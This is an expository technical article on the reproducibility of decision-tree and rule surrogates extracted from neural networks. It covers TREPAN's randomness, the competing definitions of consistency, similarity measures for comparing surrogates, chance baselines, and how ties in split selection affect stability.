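# Reproducibility of global surrogate explanations of neural networks

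## What a global surrogate is, and what can change when it is extracted again

A global surrogate is a readable model, such as a decision tree or a list of if-then rules, that imitates another model (the explained model, usually a neural network) over its whole input range. People build surrogates because a trained network can predict well without giving its users a usable account of how inputs lead to outputs, whereas a tree with a dozen questions fits on a page. Reproducibility concerns what changes when someone builds the surrogate again. Many procedures draw inputs at random or start a search from a random point, so one run may produce a tree that tests blood pressure first and the next a tree that tests age first, even though the network is unchanged.

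### Networks, surrogates and fidelity

A feedforward neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit takes the outputs x₁, x₂, … of the previous layer and computes σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where w₁, w₂, … are weights, b is a constant called the bias, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. Training usually starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to lower the error on a set of examples. After training, the weights are fixed, so the network is a function f that always gives the same output for the same input.

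*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, traces attempts to turn such functions into rules back to 1988. A typical rule has the form "if x₁ and x₅ hold and x₂ does not, then class 1". The review sorts the methods by how much they use the network's internal structure. Decompositional methods derive rules for every hidden and output unit, then chain them together. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and use only its inputs and outputs. Eclectic methods examine the internal units but produce rules that link inputs directly to outputs. Most of the surrogates discussed below come from pedagogical methods.

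An extraction is one complete run of such a procedure. The procedure supplies inputs to the network, records the network's outputs as their labels, and fits a tree or rule set to the resulting pairs. The supplied inputs are called the query sample, and they can be the network's own training inputs, newly generated inputs, or a mixture. If the procedure makes random choices, it takes them from a pseudo-random generator, a routine that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, so getting a different sequence requires a new seed.

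Fidelity measures how well the imitation succeeded. For a network f and a surrogate s that both output classes, it is the share of test inputs on which they agree:

fidelity = (number of test inputs x with s(x) = f(x)) ÷ (number of test inputs)

When the outputs are numbers, researchers usually report fidelity as the average absolute or squared difference between the surrogate's outputs and the network's. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which measures how well a model's outputs match the true answers. Copying the network's mistakes raises a surrogate's fidelity but lowers its accuracy.

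Fidelity has two limits. First, researchers measure it on a sample of inputs, because checking all of them can take too much computation. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that deciding whether a set of rules holds for every input is co-NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU unit (which passes positive numbers on and turns negative ones into zero). This means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Second, fidelity only measures how well the surrogate's outputs match the model's. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, stress that a surrogate with high fidelity need not follow the same reasoning as the model, though some papers present the score as if it showed that.

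### TREPAN, and where chance enters

TREPAN is an early and much-cited extraction algorithm whose steps show how two runs can produce different results. Craven and Shavlik (1995), in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, designed it to learn a decision tree by querying a trained network. It makes no assumptions about the network's architecture or training, and they note that it could also be used on other opaque models.

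The algorithm first runs every training example through the network and replaces the true label with the network's label. This step involves no randomness. The tree then starts as a single root that holds all the examples and has no questions yet.

Next, TREPAN chooses a question, or split, for the root. An ordinary tree learner has only its training examples, which run out quickly because every split divides them among the branches below. TREPAN can generate more examples. It estimates the distribution of each feature from the training data, using frequency counts for discrete features and a smoothed density curve for continuous ones. It then draws a random value for each feature from these distributions, combines the values into a complete input, and has the network label it. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 instances, including both training and generated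 examples, before each split.

This is the main source of randomness, and its effect depends on the size of the dataset. Their heart-disease data held 303 patients, of whom tenfold cross-validation (training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the remaining tenth, in rotation) leaves at most 273 for training. More than 700 of the 1,000 instances used to choose even the first split were therefore random draws. Their largest dataset had 20,000 examples, so the root split could meet the threshold without any draws, and randomness would enter only further down the tree, where fewer examples remain. Because TREPAN draws each feature separately, some of the generated inputs may also combine values that seldom occur together in real cases, and the network's behaviour on those inputs then helps to shape the tree.

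Using this sample, TREPAN scores the candidate splits by gain ratio. The entropy of a set of labelled instances is −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of class k. It is zero when all the instances belong to one class and largest when the classes are evenly mixed. The gain of a split is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of its branches, weighted by their size. The gain ratio is the gain divided by the entropy of the branch sizes. TREPAN then starts from the best simple split and searches for an "m-of-n" split, which is satisfied when at least m of n listed conditions hold. Each step of the search adds a condition and either leaves m unchanged or raises it by one, keeping whichever change most improves the gain ratio.

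The procedure is deterministic once the sample is drawn. But when two features score almost equally, a new sample of a thousand instances can reverse their order. The search then starts from a different feature and, because it is greedy, does not revise that choice later.

A difference at one node also affects the nodes below it. Every input that TREPAN generates for a lower node must satisfy all the splits on the path to that node, so a different root split changes the population TREPAN samples from at every node below. A disjunctive split can be satisfied in more than one way, as in "two of these three". A feature may not appear in two or more disjunctive splits on the same path, so an early disjunctive split can limit which features later disjunctive splits can use.

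TREPAN then decides which node to expand next. It gives each waiting node n the score

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

where reach(n) is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at the node and fidelity(n) is the tree's estimated agreement with the network on those inputs. The node with the highest score, which is the one with most fidelity to gain, goes first. Suppose 40% of inputs reach node A and the tree already matches the network on 90% of them, while 10% reach node B with a match of only 50%. A scores 0.04 and B scores 0.05, so B goes first. If another sample put B's match at 62%, its score would fall to 0.038 and A would go first. Where the tree can grow freely, the order hardly matters. Craven and Shavlik capped their trees at 15 internal nodes, however, and under a cap the order can determine which parts of the network's behaviour the tree describes at all.

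Random draws also help determine where a branch ends. TREPAN turns a node into a leaf when a statistical test shows with enough confidence that nearly all inputs reaching it belong to one class. It draws and labels inputs until the estimate is precise enough, with the tolerated impurity and the tolerated risk of error both set at 5%. A node whose true purity is close to 95% could therefore become a leaf in one run and be split in another. The finished trees averaged between 9.2 and 11.8 internal nodes, below the cap, so this test must have stopped the growth of at least some of them.

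Craven and Shavlik tried the method on four tasks: predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes, diagnosing heart disease, and recognising two kinds of functional region in DNA. For comparison, they ran C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data.

| Dataset | Examples | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
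| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA) | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding (DNA) | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional voting | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

These are good results for small trees. In all four tasks the extracted tree was more accurate than the one learned directly from the data, though on the promoter task the difference was not statistically significant. Fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. The paper does not compare trees extracted twice from the same network, and the fidelity figures cannot replace that comparison.

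Suppose a network approves a loan only when income is above 40,000 and debt is below 10,000. A tree that splits on income first and a tree that splits on debt first can both match the network on every input. Both then have 100% fidelity, but a reader who assumes the first split is the most important would draw opposite conclusions from them about whether income or debt matters more. Fidelity limits how often the outputs of two surrogates can differ, but it puts no comparable limit on differences in their splits. For example, if two trees each match the same heart-disease network on 94.1% of the same test cases, they can disagree with each other on at most 11.8% of those cases.

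Readers seldom see more than one tree for a given task. For example, Craven's (1996) doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, develops TREPAN at length but prints only a single "representative" tree for each of seven tasks.

### Four things reproducibility can mean

Some lists of standards for extracted rules omit agreement between repeated runs. In *Using Genetic Programming to Increase Rule Quality*, König, Johansson and Niklasson (2008) list the most common criteria as accuracy, comprehensibility (normally measured by size) and fidelity. Their algorithm, G-REX, evolves a population of candidate rules by random mutation and recombination. In that paper they applied it directly to data rather than to a network, ran it ten times for each division of the data, and kept the rule with the highest fitness. This is a sensible way to get a good rule, but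 it discards nine results that would have shown how much the rules vary.

We can call an explanation reproducible only if we specify what stayed the same between extractions. Four criteria cover the relevant cases.

| Criterion | What stays the same | What changes | What should match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repeatability | Explained model, data, settings, software, seed | Nothing except the occasion | The output, identically |
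| Extraction stability | Explained model | Seed or query sample | The output, identically or closely |
| Implementation invariance | The function the model computes | How the model is written or arranged | The output, identically |
| Retraining stability | The task and the training procedure | The network, trained again | The output, identically or closely |

Exact repeatability is the easiest kind of reproducibility to achieve and the least informative. A program that takes all its random choices from a recorded seed should pass this test, and failure usually means that something was left uncontrolled. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, list tooling and hardware among the sources of such variation, along with random seeds and data shuffling. They add that careful code can remove most of it, but may take significantly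 longer to run. Passing means that a colleague can regenerate the same tree, but a different seed might still produce a different one.

Extraction stability concerns repeated extractions from one frozen network, so any difference between two surrogates must come from the extraction procedure or the inputs it used. In TREPAN these two sources are linked, because the seed determines which inputs the algorithm generates. But a genetic method like G-REX could return different rules even from one fixed query sample, because its search is random.

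One way to test implementation invariance is to swap two units in the same hidden layer of a network, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights. This changes the stored file but not the function. A pedagogical method should pass almost automatically, apart from rounding differences. TREPAN, for example, uses only the network's outputs, so with the same seed it would build the same tree for both versions. The test is harder for a decompositional method, which derives its rules unit by unit.

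Retraining stability is the hardest of the four to interpret. A network retrained from new random weights will generally compute a somewhat different function, even when its accuracy is the same, and a surrogate that changes with it may be correctly reflecting that difference. If the extraction seed changes too, a plain comparison of the surrogates cannot separate its effect from that of retraining. Cross-validation of the kind Craven and Shavlik used has this problem because each division of the data has its own training set, network and random draws, so comparing the resulting trees would have shown that they differ but not why.

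### The several meanings of "consistency"

Papers differ in which of these related ideas they call "consistency", so anyone who reads that a method is consistent needs to check which one is meant.

In rule extraction, the term "consistency" goes back to *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995), whose classification scheme includes it as one of four measures of rule quality, along with accuracy, fidelity and comprehensibility. El Mekkaoui and colleagues define consistency as the degree to which the predictions of the extracted rules agree across different training sessions of the network. Consistency in this sense is stability under retraining, and because it compares predictions, two rule sets with no rule in common would count as consistent if they classified cases alike.

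Twelve years later, Johansson, König and Niklasson (2007), in *Inconsistency*, said the criterion requires an algorithm to produce similar rules every time someone applies it to the same problem. This is closest to extraction stability, although "the same problem" does not strictly rule out a retrained network. The requirement has also shifted from matching predictions to matching rules.

They went on to argue that the criterion is overvalued. Working with ensembles of neural networks, they found that one can normally extract several different rule sets from a single opaque model, all with high and similar accuracy, and they asked why any one of them should count as superior. They considered it an advantage to have several accurate descriptions of the same relationship. The argument is fair for someone who wants good predictors or who sees all the rule sets. It has less force for someone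 who receives one rule set and takes it to be *the* explanation, because that person would need to know that equally accurate alternatives exist. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (2023) treats run-to-run variation as a defect, and calls a method highly inconsistent if different runs return different functions. By that wording, the two loan trees above would not count against the method, because they compute the same function with their questions in a different order.

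Nauta and colleagues give a broader definition of consistency in Co-12, a set of twelve properties of good explanations that they drew up for their survey of how researchers evaluate explanation methods. They define it as how deterministic and implementation-invariant a method is. Neither criterion measures extraction stability, since TREPAN with a fixed seed would do well on both even if every new seed gave a different tree.

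Nauta and colleagues also observe that determinism is usually a design choice, which authors discuss in words, if at all, and do not quantify. Across the 361 papers in their survey, they identified only one kind of quantitative test for consistency, implementation invariance, and they cite two papers that used it. Both tested importance scores for input features, not surrogate trees or rules. One compared the scores across random initialisations of the predictive model. Networks that start from different random weights rarely end up computing the same function, so that experiment measured retraining stability under the definitions in the table above.

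Nauta and Seifert make the same substitution when they propose to test implementation invariance by training models from different initialisations or with the training data in a different order. They have some reason to do so, because they study image classifiers that recognise learned parts of objects and show those parts to the user as the explanation. The explanation is part of the network, so there is no separate extraction to repeat.

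Wurm calls a set of rules consistent if some network could obey all of them at once. For example, one rule might require an output of 0 for every input x ≤ 0, and another an output of 1 for every x between −1 and 1. These rules are contradictory because no network can satisfy both at x = 0. Consistency in this logical sense is separate from whether repeated extractions give the same rules. An extraction procedure could return this contradictory pair on every run, and two runs of another procedure could return rule sets that are each consistent but have no rule in common.

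## How to measure whether two explanations are the same

Whether two surrogates count as the same depends on the measure. For example, suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ are uniform on the unit square, and the explained model outputs 1 only when both exceed 0.5. Tree A tests whether x₁ > 0.5, outputs 0 if not, and otherwise tests whether x₂ > 0.5. Tree B applies the same two tests in the opposite order. Like the two loan trees, both have a fidelity of 100%, but their similarity is 1, 1/3, 1/4 or 0, depending on which common measure is used.

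### Functional agreement

Functional agreement ignores how a surrogate is written and compares only outputs. For surrogates s and t and inputs x drawn from a distribution D,

agree(s, t) = P(s(x) = t(x))

Turney (1995), in *Bias and the Quantification of Stability*, took this definition from unpublished work by Cullen Schaffer and used it to measure stability as the expected agreement between the results of two runs. Each of Turney's runs used a new batch of training data. The formula also applies to extraction stability if s and t come from two extractions applied to the same frozen network. Trees A and B have an agreement of 1.

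One estimates agreement by drawing n inputs and calculating the fraction on which the two surrogates match. Turney shows that the standard deviation of this estimate is at most 0.5/√n, or 0.005 for 10,000 inputs. This bound covers only the error from sampling inputs, so two surrogates can be compared precisely and still be an atypical pair.

An exact test of whether two trees agree on every input is also fast. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) compares each root-to-leaf path in one tree with every path in the other that ends in a different class. If the conditions on any such pair of paths can hold together, the trees disagree on some input; otherwise they compute the same function. Trees A and B have four pairs to check, and each contains a contradiction such as x₁ ≤ 0.5 with x₁ > 0.5, so they compute the same function. The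 paper's Python program took 3.7 seconds on trees of 1,203 nodes. Comparing two tree surrogates is therefore far easier than checking one against the network, which Wurm's result shows is hard in general.

The choice of D can change the measured agreement between two explanations. Turney preferred a uniform distribution over all possible inputs to the distribution of the training data, because correlated features in the data can hide a difference between explanations. Suppose two yes/no features always have the same value in the data, and one tree outputs the first feature while the other outputs the second. The trees give different explanations, yet their agreement is 1 on the data and falls to 0.5 only on uniform inputs, where the features vary independently.

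However, uniform inputs include combinations that may never occur, and disagreement only on those combinations does not matter to someone who only wants predictions. It seems best to report both agreement on realistic inputs, for claims about use, and agreement on independent inputs, for claims about what the surrogate depends on.

### Why Turney rejected structural measures, and why a reader may need them

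Turney considered structural alternatives, such as counting the edits needed to turn one tree into another, but raised three objections. Such measures tend to be ad hoc. Each works with only one form of representation, so it cannot compare the stability of a tree learner with that of a neural network. They also count logically equivalent descriptions as different, which Turney considered a mistake because such descriptions differ only in how they are expressed.

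The objections are sound if the aim is to compare what surrogates compute, but Turney's motivating case was about people who read trees. Process engineers were using trees to understand the causes of low yield in a factory, and they lost confidence when new batches of data produced radically different trees, even when the trees predicted well. Measuring functional agreement on uniform inputs would show that a tree had swapped one correlated cause for another, but not that it had put the same causes in a new order, which the engineers would also have noticed.

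Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018), in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, take the opposite position to Turney. They argue that measures of interpretability have to be syntactic, because the written form is what people deal with.

McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, use the same pair of trees as above to show that the written form of a tree matters in practice. If x₁ is missing and x₂ is low, a user cannot answer tree A's first question, while tree B gives the answer 0 at once. If one feature is expensive to measure, the order of the questions also affects the cost of a prediction.

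The order also reverses the ranking of the features by a common importance score, which adds up how much each feature's splits reduce Gini impurity. The impurity of a node with a share p of class 1 is 2p(1 − p), and each node is weighted by the share of inputs that reach it. At the root, p is 1/4 and the impurity is 0.375. Tree A's split on x₁ lowers the average impurity to 0.25, a reduction of 0.125, and the split on x₂ then removes the remaining 0.25. So x₂ is twice as important as x₁ in tree A, and x₁ is twice as important as x₂ in tree B. In both trees the feature in the lower question scores higher, which is the reverse of what many readers would assume from the layout. McTavish and colleagues also fitted three trees with different random seeds to data in which the output was 1 only if ten yes/no features were all 1. The trees were functionally identical, but the importance of each feature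 varied widely among them, and some useful features scored close to zero.

### Exact identity

The strictest structural test is whether two surrogates are identical once both are in a standard form. Its strictness depends on which differences the standard form removes. A light version removes only differences of layout. It writes every split with "≤" on the left branch, sorts the conditions within each rule, and sorts the rules unless their order matters, as it does in a rule list where the first matching rule applies. Trees A and B still differ in this form.

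A version that takes more computation reduces each tree to a logical formula. McTavish and colleagues collect the paths that lead to output 1, join them with "or", and simplify the result to the smallest equivalent formula. Both trees then become "x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ > 0.5", so they count as the same. For COMPAS, a dataset used to predict re-arrest, McTavish and colleagues listed all the trees of depth three or less that came close to the best achievable score. After they removed trees with pointless splits, an average of 3,913 remained, and these computed only 2,135 different functions.

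However, a function can have more than one smallest formula, as Marques-Silva and Ignatiev point out. For example, a function of three yes/no features x, y and z might output 1 unless all three are equal. One smallest formula for it is "x and not y, or y and not z, or z and not x". Another is "y and not x, or z and not y, or x and not z". A program that picks between them arbitrarily could report two equivalent trees as different. The method of McTavish and colleagues is correct only if the program always resolves such ties the same way.

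The Blake canonical form avoids the problem by listing every condition that guarantees the output and would no longer do so if any part were removed. It is unique for each function, and in this example it lists all six conditions. However, it can be very large. In a family of trees that Marques-Silva and Ignatiev constructed as a worst case, a tree of 45 nodes had 382 such conditions for one class, and a tree of 57 nodes had 1,534. Their path-by-path check is better for a yes-or-no answer.

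Two explanations reduce to the same unique logical form exactly when they agree on every possible input. A paper that reports "identical trees after simplification" therefore claims that the trees compute the same function, but the trees readers see may still look nothing alike.

### Nodes in the same position

Exact identity gives no credit for near misses. A graded measure lays one tree over the other and compares the splits that fall in the same place:

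position match = (positions where both trees split on the same feature at the same threshold) ÷ (positions where at least one tree has a split)

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, used this type of measure on trees extracted from a random forest that predicted diabetes risk. They counted the fraction of corresponding nodes with the same feature and threshold. Comparing trees of different shapes requires a convention for positions that only one tree fills, and the formula above counts those as mismatches.

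Trees A and B score 0 out of 2 because their roots test different features, and so do the nodes below. The measure reflects what a reader sees on the page, but it can overstate the difference between trees. An extra question at the top of one tree moves everything beneath it down a level, so two trees that share most of their content can score close to zero.

*Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* offers a more forgiving alternative, a distance that pairs up whole paths wherever they occur.

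In that 2023 paper, each path p in one tree either pairs with a path q in the other, which adds d(p, q) to a total, or stays unpaired, which adds its weight w(p). Here d(p, q) measures how much the two paths differ. The distance between the trees is the lowest total that any pairing achieves. It is zero only for identical trees, is symmetric, and obeys the triangle inequality. Like paths, features learned inside a network have no fixed order, so comparing them also requires matching.

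### Shared rules

A tree can also be read as a set of rules, one for each path. The Dice-Sorensen coefficient compares two rule sets R and R′ by the share of rules they have in common:

Dice(R, R′) = 2|R ∩ R′| ÷ (|R| + |R′|)

It runs from 0, for no shared rule, to 1, for identical sets. Tree A has these rules:

- if x₁ ≤ 0.5, output 0
- if x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ ≤ 0.5, output 0
- if x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ > 0.5, output 1

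Tree B has the same rules with x₁ and x₂ exchanged. The two trees share only the last rule, which counts as the same in both because the order of conditions within a rule doesn't matter. Dice is therefore 2 × 1 ÷ (3 + 3) = 1/3.

Bénard, Biau and colleagues (2019), in *SIRUS*, used the Dice coefficient to assess an algorithm that learns a short rule list directly from data by keeping the rules that recur most often in a random forest. They set the score of two empty lists at 1. They also distinguished the stability of predictions, which statistical learning theory had studied at length, from the stability of a model's internal structure, for which they knew of no general definition. On data about Titanic passengers, their method produced seven rules, of which five or six on average were the same in two folds of a cross-validation. This corresponds to a Dice score between 0.71 and 0.86 for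 two lists of seven rules.

The score depends on what counts as a rule. SIRUS also makes rules from the inner nodes of its trees. If we count those too, before pruning redundant rules, trees A and B have four rules each and still share only one, which lowers Dice to 1/4.

Thresholds are harder to compare. If a feature is continuous, two runs on independent samples will almost never split it at the same value, and Bénard and colleagues show that the expected overlap is then zero for any ordinary tree-based method. SIRUS therefore allows splits only at a few quantiles of each feature, typically the deciles, and treats two rules as equal if they use the same quantile. Dwyer and Holte (2007), in *Decision Tree Instability and Active Learning*, instead count two thresholds as equal if they lie within a chosen tolerance of each other. Either choice can change the score a lot, so a Dice score for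 continuous features means little unless the report also gives the quantiles or tolerance.

The choice among overlap coefficients matters less. In their paper on *MOSS*, a method that trades the accuracy of rule sets against their stability, Liu and Mazumder (2025) ranked seven algorithms on 30 datasets by Dice and by three alternatives. No algorithm's average rank moved by more than 0.3. Some agreement is expected because the coefficients are closely related. The Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of shared rules by the number of distinct rules across both sets, equals Dice ÷ (2 − Dice) for any single pair, and the other two equal Dice when the sets are the same size. The values can still differ. For trees A and B, Dice is 1/3 and Jaccard is 1/5.

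### Shared features and shared regions

Guidotti and Ruggieri apply the Jaccard coefficient to the features that two models use. Trees A and B both use x₁ and x₂, so they score 1. The measure is coarse because it ignores thresholds, order and direction, but it is more informative than comparing the *number* of features, which can be equal even when the features differ.

Rule overlap gives a rule covering half of all inputs no more weight than a rule covering a handful. Dwyer and Holte address this with region stability, the probability that a random input falls into equivalent leaves of the two trees. Leaves are equivalent if they have the same class and the same set of tests on their paths. In trees A and B, only the leaf for output 1 qualifies, and it covers a quarter of the unit square, so region stability is 1/4. If someone receives an explanation of a single case from one tree, there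 is therefore a 3/4 chance that the other tree would have given a different reason for the same answer.

A related approach merges all the rules for a class and compares the areas they cover. If A_c and B_c are the regions that two rule sets assign to class c, then

overlap(c) = volume(A_c ∩ B_c) ÷ volume(A_c ∪ B_c)

and a weighted average over the classes gives a single score. A rule such as "x₁ > 0.5" may have no upper limit, so its region first has to be cut down to the range of the data. For trees A and B the overlap is 1 for both classes, because merging the rules has removed the boundaries between them.

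This makes it a functional measure, though it can reveal differences that plain agreement hides. Suppose two surrogates each assign class 1 to a different 1% of the input space. They agree on 98% of inputs, yet their overlap for class 1 is zero. If class 1 is a rare disease, the zero overlap is what matters, and an average weighted by coverage would hide it again by giving 0.97.

### Which measure supports which claim

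The scores for the two trees can now be set beside the claims they would support.

| Claim about two surrogates | Measure | Trees A and B |
|---|---|---|
| They give the same outputs | Functional agreement | 1 |
| They assign the same inputs to a class | Region overlap for that class | 1 |
| They use the same features | Jaccard on features | 1 |
| They state the same rules | Dice on rules | 1/3 |
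| They give the same reason for a typical case | Region stability | 1/4 |
| They ask the same questions in the same places | Position match | 0 |
| They are the same tree apart from layout | Exact identity, light standard form | No |

If a paper says a method "finds the same explanation" on every run but doesn't name a measure, the claim could refer to any row of this table. Most readers will probably assume it refers to one of the last four.

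### From pairs to many runs

One pair of extractions says little about a procedure, so researchers repeat the extraction T times and combine the scores. The usual way is to average over all pairs:

mean similarity = [2 ÷ (T(T − 1))] × Σ sim(Rᵢ, Rⱼ), summed over i < j

Bastani and colleagues averaged the scores for all 45 pairs of 10 extracted trees, and Guidotti and Ruggieri averaged those for all 1,225 pairs of 50 models. Liu and Mazumder use the same average, but the formula in their paper multiplies by the number of pairs instead of dividing. This must be a misprint, since their reported scores lie between 0 and 1.

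The alternative is to compare each run with one reference surrogate. In their theoretical analysis, Bastani and colleagues use the tree that their algorithm would build from unlimited samples as the reference. They call an extracted tree an ε-approximation if it agrees with the reference on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. Experimenters can't build the reference tree in practice, so they have to substitute something, such as a tree extracted with a very large query sample or the tree that occurs most often.

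Comparing runs with a reference tree and comparing them with each other measure different things. Suppose 60% of extractions return the same tree and the rest all return different ones. The chance that a run matches the common tree is 0.6, but the chance that two runs match each other is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The first figure suits a user who wants to know how often a run gives the standard result, and the second suits two analysts who work separately and hope to reach the same tree. Choosing the most common tree as the reference after seeing the runs also makes the procedure look more reproducible than it is, particularly when there are few runs.

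Different patterns of agreement between runs can produce the same average score. If ten runs fall into two groups of five, with identical trees inside each group and no rules in common between the groups, 20 of the 45 pairs score 1 and the mean is 0.44. Ten trees that each share 44% of their rules with every other tree have the same mean, but they are variations on one explanation rather than two distinct explanations. A histogram of the pair scores distinguishes the two cases.

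The pairs are also not independent. With ten trees, each tree is in nine of the 45 pairs, so one odd tree affects nine scores, and the 45 pairs carry less information than 45 separate comparisons would. Turney avoided this by making a fresh random split of the data for every comparison, which requires two new runs per score. For all-pairs averages, the error should be estimated by resampling whole runs. The number of runs needed then depends on the desired precision.

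### Why a score needs a baseline

Turney noted that a learner with a constant output is perfectly stable. On the unit square, a surrogate that always outputs 0 would have an agreement of 1 between runs and a fidelity of 75%, but it would contain no information about x₁ or x₂. Researchers therefore need to report stability together with fidelity and compare both with what a procedure could score without learning anything.

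For functional agreement the calculation is simple. Two surrogates that output 1 for a random quarter of inputs, independently of each other, agree with probability 0.25² + 0.75² = 0.625. An agreement of 0.7 in this setting is barely better than chance. A standard correction is

adjusted score = (observed − expected by chance) ÷ (1 − expected by chance)

which turns 0.7 into 0.2 and leaves 1 unchanged. For two constant surrogates the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which is appropriate, because their agreement is no evidence of anything.

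Structural scores also have chance levels, which vary with the number of options. With two yes/no features, there are four possible one-condition rules, and two random sets of two rules have an expected Dice score of 0.5. With ten continuous features and nine allowed thresholds on each, there are 180 such rules, and two random sets of ten have an expected score of about 0.06. A Dice score of 0.5 would therefore be far above chance only in the second case.

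Feature overlap behaves the same way. Two trees that each use 10 of 12 features must share at least 8, so their Jaccard score cannot fall below 0.67. Guidotti and Ruggieri also report the Pearson correlation between lists that mark each feature as used or unused. This corrects for the unavoidable overlap, because its expected value is zero when the features are chosen at random. It is undefined when a model uses every feature, as trees A and B do.

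Random rules are often still too weak a comparison, because tree learners have biases unrelated to the explained model. For example, Bénard and colleagues mention a tendency to split on categorical features with many categories. Two extractions could share such splits even if the network ignored the feature. A stricter baseline runs the same extraction procedure on the same inputs after shuffling the network's labels, which preserves the learner's biases and the class balance but removes the link between input and output. Procedures like TREPAN that request new labels as they run need a different control, such as a second network trained on shuffled labels.

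## Theory: when repeated extractions should agree

An extraction procedure can have the network label as many new inputs as the user's resources allow. A larger query sample should reduce the effect of chance. Theory supports this when one surrogate is better than all others, and gives a rough estimate of how many queries are needed. When several surrogates are tied for best, however, no number of queries determines which one a run will return.

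### The tree that unlimited queries would give

Bastani and colleagues call their reference tree the exact greedy decision tree. It starts from a fixed distribution P over inputs, which in their algorithm is a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions fitted to the training inputs. For any region C of the input space, let

H(C) = Pr[C] × (1 − Σ Pr[f(x) = y | C]²), summed over the classes y

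This is the Gini impurity of the region, weighted by the share of inputs that fall in it. The tree begins as a single leaf with the most common label. For each leaf, with region C, every feature i and every threshold t has a gain

gain(i, t) = H(C) − H(C and xᵢ ≤ t) − H(C and xᵢ > t)

The procedure repeatedly makes the split with the highest gain anywhere in the tree until the tree reaches its size limit or the best gain is zero. Because all the probabilities are exact, the result depends only on the explained model, P and the size limit.

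A real extraction has to estimate these probabilities from n inputs drawn at each node. Bastani and colleagues draw inputs directly from the node's region, so every node gets its full n inputs, however deep it is. They use Gaussians in which the features are independent. For each input, they calculate how much of each Gaussian lies inside the region, pick a Gaussian in proportion to that amount, and draw each feature from the part of its curve that the region allows. If they instead drew from P and discarded the inputs that missed the node, a node that one input in 16 reaches would use only one draw in 16.

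By their theorem, for any ε and δ above zero, there is a large enough n that the extracted tree agrees with the exact greedy tree on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs from P, with probability at least 1 − δ. Two independent runs with that n therefore agree with each other on at least a fraction 1 − 2ε of inputs, with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

The theorem guarantees functional agreement, which is weaker than identical structure. The proof shows that each node eventually tests the right feature. But a threshold on a continuous feature only approaches its ideal value, so two runs will almost never produce exactly the same threshold, however large the sample.

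The theorem also has several conditions. P must have a bounded density and a bounded range, and it must be the same in both runs, since a newly fitted P would define a different exact tree. The trees must be complete to a fixed depth. The real algorithm limits tree size instead, so a near-tie between two leaves can decide which one gets split, and the theorem excludes this source of variation. The best split at every node and the best label at every leaf must be unique. Bastani and colleagues consider an exact tie "very unlikely in practice".

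### Ties and near-ties

The function behind trees A and B, which outputs 1 only when x₁ and x₂ both exceed 0.5, violates the uniqueness condition at the root. Splitting either feature at 0.5 has a gain of 0.125, and no other split has a higher gain. In a query sample, the two estimated gains will usually differ a little. The split on x₁ has the higher estimated gain if the sample has fewer inputs with high x₁ and low x₂ than inputs with low x₁ and high x₂, because it leaves the first group mixed with class 1. Both groups have the same expected size, so if the program breaks exact ties at random, each split is chosen half the time. Two runs therefore share a root with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½, regardless of the number of queries.

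This tie does not affect predictions, because either root leads to the same function once the tree has its second question. Other ties can produce trees that predict differently. Suppose the network outputs 1 only when both features exceed 0.4, and the surrogate is limited to one question. Then "x₁ > 0.4" and "x₂ > 0.4" tie for the best question. Each one-question tree has a fidelity of 76%, but the two disagree whenever exactly one feature exceeds 0.4, which is 48% of inputs. More queries do not reduce that figure, so the theorem's uniqueness condition is necessary.

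Lu and Lee (2022), in *Distillation Decision Tree*, call this behaviour split oscillation. If m splits are equally good and the algorithm picks one of them uniformly at random, it chooses each with probability 1/m, however large the sample. In a real run, though, sampling error usually determines which split is chosen, and with three or more tied splits it can make some more likely than others. All the thresholds in an interval can also tie, for instance when no inputs fall between 0.4 and 0.6.

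Lu and Lee set aside the case where every possible split is optimal, as rare or of little practical significance. One example is an XOR function whose output is 1 when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ exceeds 0.5. Any first split leaves both branches evenly mixed, so every gain is zero. The exact greedy tree is then a single leaf with 50% fidelity, although a tree with three splits would match the network perfectly. In a sampled tree, sampling noise would produce small positive gains, and the root split could fall almost anywhere. Networks probably seldom compute anything so symmetric, but the example shows that agreement with the exact greedy tree does not guarantee fidelity to the network.

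Some exact ties come from the way people encode data. If a dataset has one column for "smoker" and another for "non-smoker", splits on the two columns are always tied, though a reader would hardly mind which one appears. For other features, Bastani and colleagues are probably right that exact ties are rare. Near-ties are the larger problem, because at realistic sample sizes they act almost like ties.

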